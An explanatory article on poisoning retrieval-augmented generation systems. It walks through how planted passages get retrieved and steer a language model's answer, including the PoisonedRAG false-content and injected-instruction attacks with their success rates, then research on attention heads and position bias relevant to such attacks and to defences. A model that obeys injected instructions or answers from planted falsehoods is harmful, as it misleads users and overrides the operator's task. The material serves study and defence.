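# Manipulating What a Language Model Attends to in Retrieved Text

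## How retrieved text reaches a language model's answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a collection of documents, called the corpus, and puts them in a language model's prompt along with the question. The model can then use facts that are newer than its training data or were never in it, such as those in a company's internal files. Google's AI Overviews, Bing and Perplexity answer questions this way.

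The method also lets anyone who can add text to the corpus try to influence the answers. Retrieved text affects the answer through attention, the calculation that sets how much each new word of the answer draws on each earlier word. An attacker may therefore try to write a passage that receives an unusually large share of attention, and a defender may look for such passages. How well either approach works depends on details of the calculation and on how many of the attacker's passages reach the model.

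### From a question to a prompt

In *PoisonedRAG*, a study of attacks on RAG, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) use the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as an example throughout. The corpus searched to answer such a question can be very large. One of theirs was a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, which they cut into 21,015,324 pieces of 100 words each.

A component called the retriever searches the corpus for the few passages relevant to the question. It turns the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares that list with the embedding of every passage in the corpus. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The retriever scores each passage by how closely the two lists match, usually by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products (the dot product). It returns the k passages with the highest scores, where k is commonly 5 or 10. Some systems add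 a reranker, another model that rescores these passages before any reach the language model. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tests attacks on such systems.

Software then joins the pieces into one prompt. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, write it as

instructions ⊕ passage 1 ⊕ … ⊕ passage k ⊕ question

where ⊕ means placing one text after another. The language model that reads this prompt and writes the answer is the generator. Earlier retrieval systems had needed specialised architectures to take in documents. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) did without them: it put the documents ahead of the ordinary input and left the model's weights alone. The convenience has a price. The operator's instructions, a paragraph from an encyclopedia and a paragraph that an attacker posted last week all arrive as stretches of the same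 text. Separators can show the model where a passage begins, but separators are only more text.

The generator writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. If it picks the first token of a wrong name, that token affects the probabilities at later steps.

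### What happens inside the generator

Most current language models descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token's vector separately. Because only attention moves information between tokens, a retrieved passage can affect the answer only through attention.

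For every token, the model computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current vector by learned matrices. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that point in the text. The key represents the kind of information the token can provide. The value is the information the token passes on when another token attends to it. *Machine Learning* (2025) suggests thinking of keys as detectors for certain types of query that route attention to the matching value.

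Suppose the generator has written "The CEO of OpenAI is" and must now produce a name. The model takes the query of the latest token and forms its dot product with the key of every token so far. A high product means a good match. Tokens in a passage that names a chief executive will probably score well here, and tokens in a passage about office furniture will not. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole calculation in one line:

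Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors of all tokens, one per row, so QKᵀ is a table of every query's dot product with every key. The number of entries in each key is d, which is 64 in the original model. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, so scores would spread out more as keys got longer. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores hamper training.

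The softmax function converts a row of scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The layer then multiplies the weights by V to get a weighted average of the value vectors, and adds that average to the token's own vector.

Generators also have a causal rule that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this rule by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

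Each layer runs the attention calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices and attention weights. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention block and six layers in each of its two stacks, and current models have many more. Any single figure for "the attention a passage receives" therefore summarises many separate weights.

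### Ten passages and a fixed total

Because the weights sum to 1, one token can gain weight only if others lose it. A simplified case with one head, one answer token and ten retrieved passages, each with a single score, shows how steep the effect is. If the scores are equal, each passage gets 10% of the weight. If one passage scores s higher than each of the other nine, its weight is eˢ / (eˢ + 9).

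| Lead of one passage's score | Its weight | Weight of each other passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 69% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.6% |

A lead of 2 gives the favoured passage about 45% of the weight, and a lead of 3 gives it about 69%, more than the other nine combined. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to all ten doesn't change the weights. If two passages each lead the remaining eight by 2, they get 65% of the weight between them.

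In a real prompt, every token has its own score, and a passage's weight is the sum over its tokens. This makes it harder for one passage to dominate than the table suggests. If each of the ten passages has 100 tokens, and five tokens in one passage score 3 higher than every other token, that passage gets 18% of the weight rather than 69%. Those five tokens would have to score 5 higher to bring it to 48%.

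The instructions, the question and the answer so far also receive attention weight. The first token of the prompt often does too, and it can draw a great deal of attention while carrying little content (an attention sink). Passages are easier to compare by their passage attention share, which is the fraction of the attention on all retrieved passages that goes to one passage. This share doesn't account for the value vectors. A head passes on each token's weight multiplied by its value vector, so a large weight on a token with a very small value vector changes little.

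### Two routes into the answer

Information moves directly from a passage to the answer when, as just described, an answer token attends to passage tokens and takes in their value vectors.

Each passage also attends to the passages before it. After the first layer, the vector of a word in passage 7 contains information from the preceding text, including passages 1 to 6. The next layer computes its key and value vectors from this mixture, so when the answer later attends to passage 7, it can pick up something that came from passage 3. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, argue that researchers have overlooked this source of weakness. They point out that causal attention suits continuous prose, where each sentence follows from the last. Retrieved documents may be unrelated or contradict each other, and a false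 one can then alter how the model represents a true one. Their defence blocks attention between passages.

Because of the causal rule, this indirect route depends on the order of the passages. A false passage in third place can affect how the model processes passages 4 to 10, but not the first two. In last place, it can't affect any other passage, so it can influence the output only through the tokens of the question and the answer. When the question comes at the end, as in Choudhary and colleagues' prompt, its tokens can attend to every passage, but no passage token can attend to the question. The indirect route also makes it harder to tell from attention weights which passage is responsible for a false answer, since the model may attend heavily to an accurate passage whose representation includes content from a false one.

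### What the attacker can do

Most studies of these attacks share a threat model in which the attacker can add passages to the corpus but cannot change the operator's instructions, the user's question, the language model or anyone else's passages. A passage that the attacker adds to change the answer is a poisoned passage, and retrieved passages that the attacker did not write are benign. Such access is plausible. Zou and colleagues mention malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news, hostile websites, and insiders with access to a company's private database. They also cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, which they call conservative.

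The studies differ on how much the attacker knows and can add, and these assumptions affect the results at least as much as the cleverness of the attack does. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the corpus or query the generator. The attacker also has no access to the retriever in their black-box setting, but has its weights in their white-box setting, which is realistic where a system uses a public retriever. In both settings, the attacker can add five passages per question to a system that retrieves five. Choudhary and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system and the corpus but can supply only a minority of the retrieved passages, because they consider a majority impractical to plant and maintain. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows a single poisoned text per question.

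Whatever the budget, a poisoned passage has to get past the retriever and then change the answer:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer, given retrieval)

*PoisonedRAG* includes comparison attacks that each lack one factor. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, passages built only to match the question filled every retrieved slot but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. Passages optimised only to steer a language model never reached the prompt, and the model gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time.

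*Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) reports the two factors separately, though with looser criteria. A poisoned passage counts as a retrieval success if it matches the question better than the original passage did, and as a generation success if it makes the correct answer less likely. Of the passages that a small open model wrote for Natural Questions using the PoisonedRAG method, 39.2% passed the retrieval test, 54.0% the generation test and 19.8% both.

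Many experiments skip retrieval and put the poisoned passage straight into the retrieved set. Dekel and colleagues call this the in-set setting, as opposed to in-corpus, and use it for their main results. It isolates the part of the attack in which attention matters, but it overestimates the danger to a deployed system, where the attacker must also get the passage retrieved.

### False content and injected instructions

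Poisoned passages can affect the generator in two ways. Some contain false content, which corrupts the evidence for the task. For example, a passage names the wrong person as the head of OpenAI, and the model answers from it, as its operator asked. Others contain an injected instruction, a command hidden in the text that the model may follow as if the user had given it, instead of doing the original task.

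PoisonedRAG is the standard example of an attack that uses false content. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then tries to create passages that each rank in the retriever's top k for that question and make the generator give the wrong answer when used as its only context. The attack does not use attention weights, unlike some later attacks that optimise passages to attract attention.

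Zou and colleagues measured attack success rate, the fraction of test questions on which the model gives the attacker's intended output. They used 100 questions from each of three datasets, planted five poisoned passages for each question, and retrieved five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and 91% from MS-MARCO (web search questions).

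For injected instructions under the same conditions, the rates were 62%, 93% and 71%. Much of the gap between the two attacks probably comes from retrieval. On Natural Questions, poisoned passages made up 73% of the retrieved text in the instruction attack and 96% in PoisonedRAG. On HotpotQA, where nearly every retrieved passage was poisoned in both attacks, the rate for instructions was within six percentage points of the rate for false content.

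### How much the headline figures mean

A success rate of 97% sounds like proof that a few planted passages can overpower a corpus of millions. But in that experiment the generator saw almost nothing except the attacker's text, and poisoned passages had hardly any competition for attention. A further experiment by Zou and colleagues is more informative. They fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five that the generator received, with these black-box success rates:

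| Poisoned passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one poisoned passage appears among four benign ones, the model still gives the poisoned passage's answer about half the time, far more than the one time in five expected if each passage had equal influence. The model may be paying disproportionate attention to the poisoned passage. Another possible explanation is that the poisoned passage answers the question outright, while some of the benign ones do not answer it. Without any attack, the system got only 70% of the Natural Questions items right, so on some questions the benign passages may have given little support for the correct answer. Choudhary and colleagues dispute that a single passage is enough and argue that a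 properly built RAG system is far more robust.

The measured success rate also depends on the scoring. Zou and colleagues, like most who followed them, count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. When they read the outputs themselves, they got similar figures, such as 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4. One output they reclassified credited the wrong composer "in an alternate universe" and then named the right one.

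String matching can overstate an attack's success by much more when the model has benign passages to compare with the planted one. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and retrieved five passages. The attack succeeded on 60 questions according to string matching, but a language model acting as judge labelled only 35 of the answers as endorsing the false claim and another 9 as uncertain. They also added a defence and read 20 answers that string matching had marked as newly successful attacks. Of these, 14 mentioned the false claim but doubted or rejected it. Success rates based on string matching are probably best read as upper estimates when the retrieved passages conflict.

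The attack succeeds less often against more recent generators, though results vary a lot with the set-up. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave models ten passages, three or five of them from PoisonedRAG. With no dedicated defence, the attack's success rate, measured by string matching, was 68–87% of questions for Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, and 22–40% for GPT-4o.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten planted passages per HotpotQA question. Under five of the defences, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 47–65% of questions, this time as judged by a language model. A simple filter that discards passages that closely repeat the user's question cut the rate to 9.2% for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

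## The attention heads that carry retrieved text into the answer

Attention may or may not explain why a single poisoned passage so often prevailed over four benign ones in Zou and colleagues' experiment. Researchers test such explanations by identifying which attention heads take information from the prompt, then disabling them to see what happens to the answer. Nearly all of this work uses open models and ordinary documents that nobody has tampered with, so it describes the mechanisms an attack would have to exploit rather than attacks themselves.

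### Three kinds of test

The simplest test is to record attention weights over many answers and compare the weights with what the model wrote. A researcher might find that the model tends to repeat a passage's answer when that passage receives a large share of the attention. This can pick out promising heads from the thousand or so in a model, but it can't show that the attention caused the answer. A clearly worded passage could attract attention and also affect the answer in some other way. Attention weights also leave out the value vectors, which is one reason researchers dispute how much the weights explain.

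Another test keeps the prompt the same and changes the attention. The researcher can set chosen attention weights to zero, such as those on an injected instruction, or can switch off whole heads or scale their output. Since the prompt is identical when the model runs again, any change in the answer must come from the intervention.

Masking heads can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use, so the model may fail because it is damaged rather than because it has lost the relevant information. Careful experimenters therefore also mask an equal number of random heads and check that the model can still do other tasks. Masking can also make an important head look unimportant if other heads compensate for its loss.

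The remaining test changes the input, for example by deleting a passage or swapping one name for another. An attacker who can only add text is limited to this kind of change. The test measures the text's total effect, but new text changes the keys, values and attention weights of every head at once, so the test can't separate their effects. *PoisonedRAG* reports success rates from this kind of test.

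To show that an attack works by drawing attention, researchers need to test whether the attacker's wording both raises attention to the passage and changes the answer. They also need to test whether returning attention to its earlier level, with the wording still in place, restores the old answer. Research on ordinary retrieval mostly offers evidence that certain heads are necessary, which is only part of that argument.

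### Heads that copy from the prompt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a retrieval head in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used a "needle in a haystack" test, which inserts a short sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle describes eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as San Francisco's best activity.

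They counted a head as copying a token when the model output a token from the needle and, at that same step, the head gave its largest attention weight to that token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is then

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, varying the needle's position and the length of the text, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

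In models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral), only about 3–6% of heads passed that threshold, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything. Fine-tuning hardly changed which heads copied, with a correlation above 0.8 between the scores in a base model and its later variants. Between families the correlation was below 0.1, as expected, since nothing in separate training runs would make the same function develop in the same numbered head.

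The retrieval score is only a correlation, so Wu and colleagues also tested the heads by masking them. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's performance on the needle test below 50%. Masking random heads lowered performance much less.

Masking more heads changed the errors. At first the model gave partial answers, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. Later it made up fluent answers, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. When it did this, the remaining retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, an attention sink. Another error occurred without any masking. The retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong sentence, and the model reported irrelevant text from the haystack. This error is closest to what an attacker wants, because the heads are working normally but on the wrong text.

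### Masking heads when the model answers from documents

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on a more realistic task, answering questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have memorised. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1%, while masking other heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads had little effect on standard benchmark questions that the model answered without written reasoning, presumably because it was relying on memory.

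Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, ran a larger test on paragraph-length answers. They used Wu and colleagues' method to find retrieval heads in three Llama-2 chat models and masked up to 100 of them. The questions came from CLAPNQ, a set of real web searches, each with one document that contained the answer and four more from Wikipedia. An automatic checker judged whether the documents supported each sentence of the answer. The average faithfulness scores, out of 100, were:

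| Model | No masking | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 35.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.1 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 86.4 | 51.5 | 88.2 |

The 70B result is the most striking because masking a hundred heads, only 2% of the model's total, still lowered the score by 35 points. In the 7B model, a hundred heads are about 10% of the total. Only 3–6% of heads normally pass the threshold, so the 7B mask probably also covered heads that rarely copy.

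Faithfulness here means agreement with the documents, whether or not they are true, so an answer that repeats a poisoned passage would score as fully faithful. Huang and colleagues then used the masked models' bad answers as negative examples in training. Together with a change to how the model selects words, this raised the average faithfulness of Llama-2-7B across five datasets from 73.0 with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.4. They had chosen documents that contained enough information for a correct answer, but with a poisoned corpus, a model that follows its documents more closely might be easier to mislead.

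### Different heads for different tokens

A list of retrieval heads is based on averages over many tests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, looked instead at which heads copy at each token. Their needles were random strings of characters, which no model could have seen in training. In the table below, overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them (the Jaccard similarity).

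| Model | Average heads active per token | Heads active at least once | Overlap with the 20 top-ranked heads | Overlap between successive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

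The active heads change a great deal from one token to the next. Their overlap with the top-ranked heads is easy to misread because it can't exceed 13/20, or 0.65, when 13 heads are active and the list has 20. Judging from the averages, roughly 8 or 9 of the 13 active heads in Llama-3.1-8B were on the list.

When Lin and colleagues lengthened the list to 100 heads, the overlap for this model fell to 0.12. The highest possible overlap between 13 active heads and a list of 100 is 0.13, so nearly all the active heads were on the list. Lin and colleagues instead took the drop as evidence that even a long fixed list misses most of the active heads. The numbers fit better with a fixed pool of about a hundred heads, from which the model uses a different small subset for each token. A defence that monitors only ten or twenty heads could miss some of those that copy the decisive word.

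Lin and colleagues also masked the active heads. At each step they ran the model once to see which heads were copying, switched those off and generated the token again. Llama-3.1-8B then failed almost everywhere on the needle test. Masking the same average number of top-ranked or random heads did far less damage. When they masked active heads gradually, accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the 20th head. Some other heads started copying in response, including four to seven from the top-20 list, but they didn't restore the answer.

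The comparison somewhat favors the active heads, because Lin and colleagues chose them by looking at the same token they then tried to suppress, so a list made in advance was bound to do worse. Still, the pattern held on HotpotQA, where they scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the supporting facts, excluding attention sinks and the most recent tokens.

Following heads token by token had a modest practical benefit. Lin and colleagues gave the model only the parts of the context that five selected heads attended to. For Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the five heads afresh at each step gave an F1 score of 0.56 on HotpotQA, against 0.51 for a fixed five. For Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better, 0.54 against 0.50. In the other three models, the gain from choosing afresh was under 0.02.

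### Retrieval without copying

Models often express the content of a passage in words the passage doesn't contain, and a score that rewards copying overlooks heads that help with this. In an example from Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt and its output makes the answer "Yuki" more likely. They score a head by combining where it attends with what it passes on:

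contribution of a token = attention weight × effect of its value vector on the answer's score

The effect can be positive, negative or close to zero. In one illustration, a head with a weight of 0.30 on the relevant words contributes almost nothing, while a head with a weight of 0.08 contributes a lot. A head's overall score is its contribution from the needle minus its contribution from an equal length of other text.

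Gema and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families on questions whose answers require understanding the needle. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads that ranked highest on their score reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones (ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.401 to zero, while disabling the top 50 copying heads reduced it to 0.292. Without the heads that Gema and colleagues had found, the model's accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, also fell from 0.55 to 0.08. It could still recall memorised facts and do arithmetic, so disabling those heads had not damaged all its abilities.

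Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by attention alone, again subtracting the figure for other text. Disabling the top 50 heads in this ranking reduced the Qwen3-8B score to 0.148, much closer to zero than disabling the copying heads had. The two rankings worked about equally well in two of the other models, and attention alone worked better in Gemma-3-27B. Using value vectors made the ranking more reliable across models, but attention weights alone contained much of the information.

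### Keeping, removing and flattening attention to a sentence

Switching off a head removes everything it carries. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) made a narrower change, altering only the attention paid to particular words. They studied hybrid models, which combine attention layers with recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text forward. About one layer in three uses attention in RecurrentGemma-2B and 9B, compared with one in eight in Jamba-Mini-1.6.

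With every attention head switched off, all three hybrid models scored zero on the needle test, even when the prompt repeated the text and question. So the recurrent layers could not do the retrieval by themselves. This had to be tested because recurrent layers can also move information between tokens, whereas in an ordinary transformer only attention does.

The more detailed experiment used only RecurrentGemma-2B, with 100 prompts that all contained the same needle. For the results below, Michalak and Abreu let the model process the prompt normally and changed its attention only while it wrote the answer.

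| Attention while writing the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Attention to the needle removed | 3.7% |
| Only attention to the needle kept | 85.7% |
| Only attention to the needle kept, and spread evenly over its tokens | 3.7% |

Removing attention to the needle nearly eliminated correct answers, as expected. Keeping only the attention to the needle raised the score well above normal, even though the needle's attention weights did not change. The improvement came from removing attention to the rest of the text, which had apparently been interfering.

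Flattening the weights did as much damage as removing them. The unmodified weights had a sharp peak on the token that the model needed to write next, and that peak probably moves along the sentence as the model writes. Spreading the weight evenly removes the peak, and Michalak and Abreu concede that the method was probably inadequate for this reason. The result still shows that passage attention share can mislead, because it would be the same in the last two rows of the table, which differ by 82 points.

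These figures may not apply to the transformers in most RAG systems. The experiment tested one small hybrid with a low normal score, and its attention layers have a window of only 2,048 tokens, while the prompts ran to 4,096. In an ordinary transformer, which has attention in every layer, a passage might still influence the answer indirectly through later text after direct attention to it is removed. The moving peak is more likely to generalise, because it matches the way retrieval heads copy in Llama, Qwen and other transformers.

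### The prompt against the model's memory

A poisoned passage often has to compete with facts the model memorised in training as well as with other passages. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes heads that favour the memorised answer (memory heads) from heads that favour the one in the prompt (in-context heads). Scaling the value vectors of individual heads up or down on 200 examples switched the answer from one source to the other in some cases. It was easier to push the model towards the prompt than towards its memory. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) also reports different internal mechanisms for the two sources.

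Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that carry retrieved text into the answer in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used NQ-Swap, a dataset whose passages contain a false answer in place of the correct one. If a passage describes Mike Tyson as a former firefighter, for example, a model asked about his work can answer "firefighter" from the passage or "boxer" from memory. This setup is close to an attack with false content, but the model sees only one passage, with no benign ones to contradict it.

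For each answer, they worked backwards through the network to estimate how much each head contributed. They then took each head's average contribution when the model answered from a false passage and subtracted its average when the model answered correctly with no passage. They labelled the 100 heads with the highest differences "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads", which supply memorised facts.

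Masking either group of heads lowered performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking 20 heads of the relevant group lowered it by 14–64%, depending on the dataset and type of question, and masking 100 lowered it by 44–69%. Heads found on NQ-Swap also mattered on a separate set of trivia questions. Masking 20 in-context heads lowered performance about as much as masking 100 heads chosen by attention weights and copying, so this method, like that of Gema and colleagues, identified the important heads more efficiently.

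Switching off the in-context heads would be a poor defence against poisoned passages, because it also made the model worse at answering from memory. This is probably because some of these heads process the question itself. Switching off the parametric heads slightly increased how often the model gave the false passage's answer.

Kahardipraja and colleagues also tested whether attention to a phrase is enough to make a model write it, which masking experiments can't show. They inserted the title of a poem, such as "The Road Not Taken", into an unrelated biography, asked no question, and forced 30 to 40 retrieval heads to attend to the title. The models then wrote out the title about 90% of the time on the examples used to choose the number of heads. An attacker who can only write text can't control the heads directly and would have to achieve a similar effect through wording.

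The division between the two kinds of head is not fixed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that heads switched roles on the ParaConflict benchmark when the strength of the contradiction between the prompt and the model's memory changed slightly. Adjusting a single head therefore did not steer the models reliably, and the effect of adjusting several heads together was not the sum of their separate effects.

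In each layer, attention is followed by a small feed-forward network, and these networks hold much of what the model has memorised. According to research summarised in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), they can overwrite information that attention has brought in from the prompt. A model can therefore attend to a poisoned passage and still answer from memory. That may not protect users much against well-written falsehoods. In an earlier experiment that *Three Regimes* cites, when fluent passages contradicted the models' memory, the models followed the passages 96% of the time.

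### Wrong answers despite the right evidence

RAG systems sometimes give wrong answers even when the retrieved passages contain the right one. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how evidence moves through a model when it answers correctly and when it doesn't. They had Llama-3-8B answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers selected 500 correct and 500 incorrect ones from each dataset.

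The researchers built an attribution graph for each answer. Its points represent tokens at successive layers, and its arrows show how much each point contributed to another. The calculation replaces the feed-forward networks with simpler approximations and freezes the attention weights at the values they had when the model wrote the answer. These changes make the contributions additive, so a researcher can trace the answer back through the network to words in the question and the passages.

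In all three datasets, the graphs of correct answers had longer chains of steps and more connections than those of incorrect answers, which were more fragmented and had more of the evidence flowing through a single dominant point. A second model, Qwen-3-8B, showed the same differences. A classifier trained on the graphs also predicted whether an answer was correct better than the model did when judging its own answers. These findings are correlational, so a concentrated flow of evidence could cause wrong answers or could just result from the model failing to connect the facts.

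Guo and colleagues then studied 667 MuSiQue questions with both helpful and distracting passages. When the model answered correctly, more information flowed among the tokens of the question, particularly in the first eight layers. When it answered incorrectly, more information flowed directly from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. They suggest that the model was picking up text that resembled the question before it had fully processed the question. An attacker can easily write such text, and a poisoned passage already has to resemble the question to be retrieved.

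To test this explanation, they changed the attention while keeping the prompts the same. They strengthened attention among question tokens in the early layers, weakened attention to the retrieved passages in those layers, and strengthened the link between the question and the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. Because they made all three changes at once, the gain can't be credited to the question tokens alone. They also appear to have used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and test the remedy, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

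The graphs also don't explain how the model set its attention weights, the step that matters most for an attack on attention. Because those weights are frozen, an attribution graph shows only what passed from one token to another at those weights. It can reveal that the evidence for a wrong answer flowed mainly from one distracting passage, but not whether the passage drew attention through its wording, its resemblance to the question or its place in the prompt.

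## How position affects the attention a passage gets

A passage's position in the prompt can affect how much attention it receives, regardless of what it says. Models often answer best when the text they need is at the start or end of a long prompt and worse when it is in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". If attention follows the same pattern, a poisoned passage could gain influence from its position alone, and a defender who looks for unusual attention could mistake a benign passage near the start or end for an attack.

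### Separating position from relevance

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Vicuna-7B questions from Natural Questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They examined the questions the model got wrong when this document was in tenth place. Attention, averaged over all layers and heads, was highest for the first and last documents. The pattern remained when they shuffled the documents, so it didn't depend on their content. In 74% of cases, the model's answer most resembled a document in the half that received more attention.

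They describe the attention that a passage receives as a sum:

attention = relevance + position bias + noise

One way to measure the bias is to put the same dummy document in each position in turn. Its relevance stays constant, so any change in the attention it gets comes from position. Subtracting the dummy's score from a real passage's score in the same position leaves the passage's relevance, apart from a constant that is the same for every passage. For example, suppose the first passage gets 30 units of attention and the fifth gets 15, while the dummy gets 28 in first position and 8 in fifth. The corrected scores are 2 and 7, so the fifth passage now ranks higher.

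Hsieh and colleagues put the relevant document in the middle, ranked all the documents by attention and counted how often the relevant one was in the top three (Recall@3):

| Documents in the prompt | Random choice | Uncorrected attention | Corrected attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.743 |
| 20 | 0.150 | 0.205 | 0.683 |

Using uncorrected attention to pick three documents did little better than picking three at random. The model's attention contained information about relevance, but position hid most of it. A detector that compares raw passage attention shares could have the same problem.

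While the model wrote its answers, they also rescaled its attention to match the corrected scores. With the relevant document in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points across two models and two datasets. The prompt was the same, so the change in attention must have caused the improvement.

The sum is only an approximation. It implies that if one document gets more attention in first place than in fifth, any other document should too, and this kind of prediction held for 83% of the pairs tested. It also implies that the more relevant of two documents should get more attention at any given position, which held for 72%. The correction is slow because the model has to process the dummy once for each position.

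### Why one corrected round of sorting falls short

Attention sorting uses a model's attention to put documents in a better order. It measures how much attention each document gets as the model begins its answer, moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the prompt, and repeats the process. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting for position bias would make one round as effective as five. The correction estimated the bias from the documents already in the prompt, assuming that nearly all were irrelevant, so it didn't need a dummy document. An automated research system designed and ran the experiment.

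Each prompt had about 28,000 tokens and 166 documents, one of which contained the answer. These were the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No sorting | One round | One corrected round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

In the first model, one ordinary round already moved the relevant document to about 165th place out of 166 on average, so there was almost nothing for the correction to improve. The correction helped in the second model, which strongly favours the end of the prompt, but it closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five.

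Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting does more than remove position bias, but they didn't measure what else it does. Attention to a distant document may be noisy as well as low. Subtracting the average bias leaves that noise, whereas each new round of sorting measures attention again with the document in a different place and among different neighbours. Tang and colleagues also tuned this correction for average bias on the questions they used to test it, so it might do even worse on new ones.

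### Where the bias comes from

Part of the bias may come from the transformer's design. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates that models favour the start and end of a prompt even before training. They favour the start because of the causal rule, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an untrained model spreads each token's attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. The second token gives half its attention to the first, the third token gives it a third, and so on. In a 1,000-token prompt, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, while the last receives 0.001, all from itself. Further layers compound this advantage.

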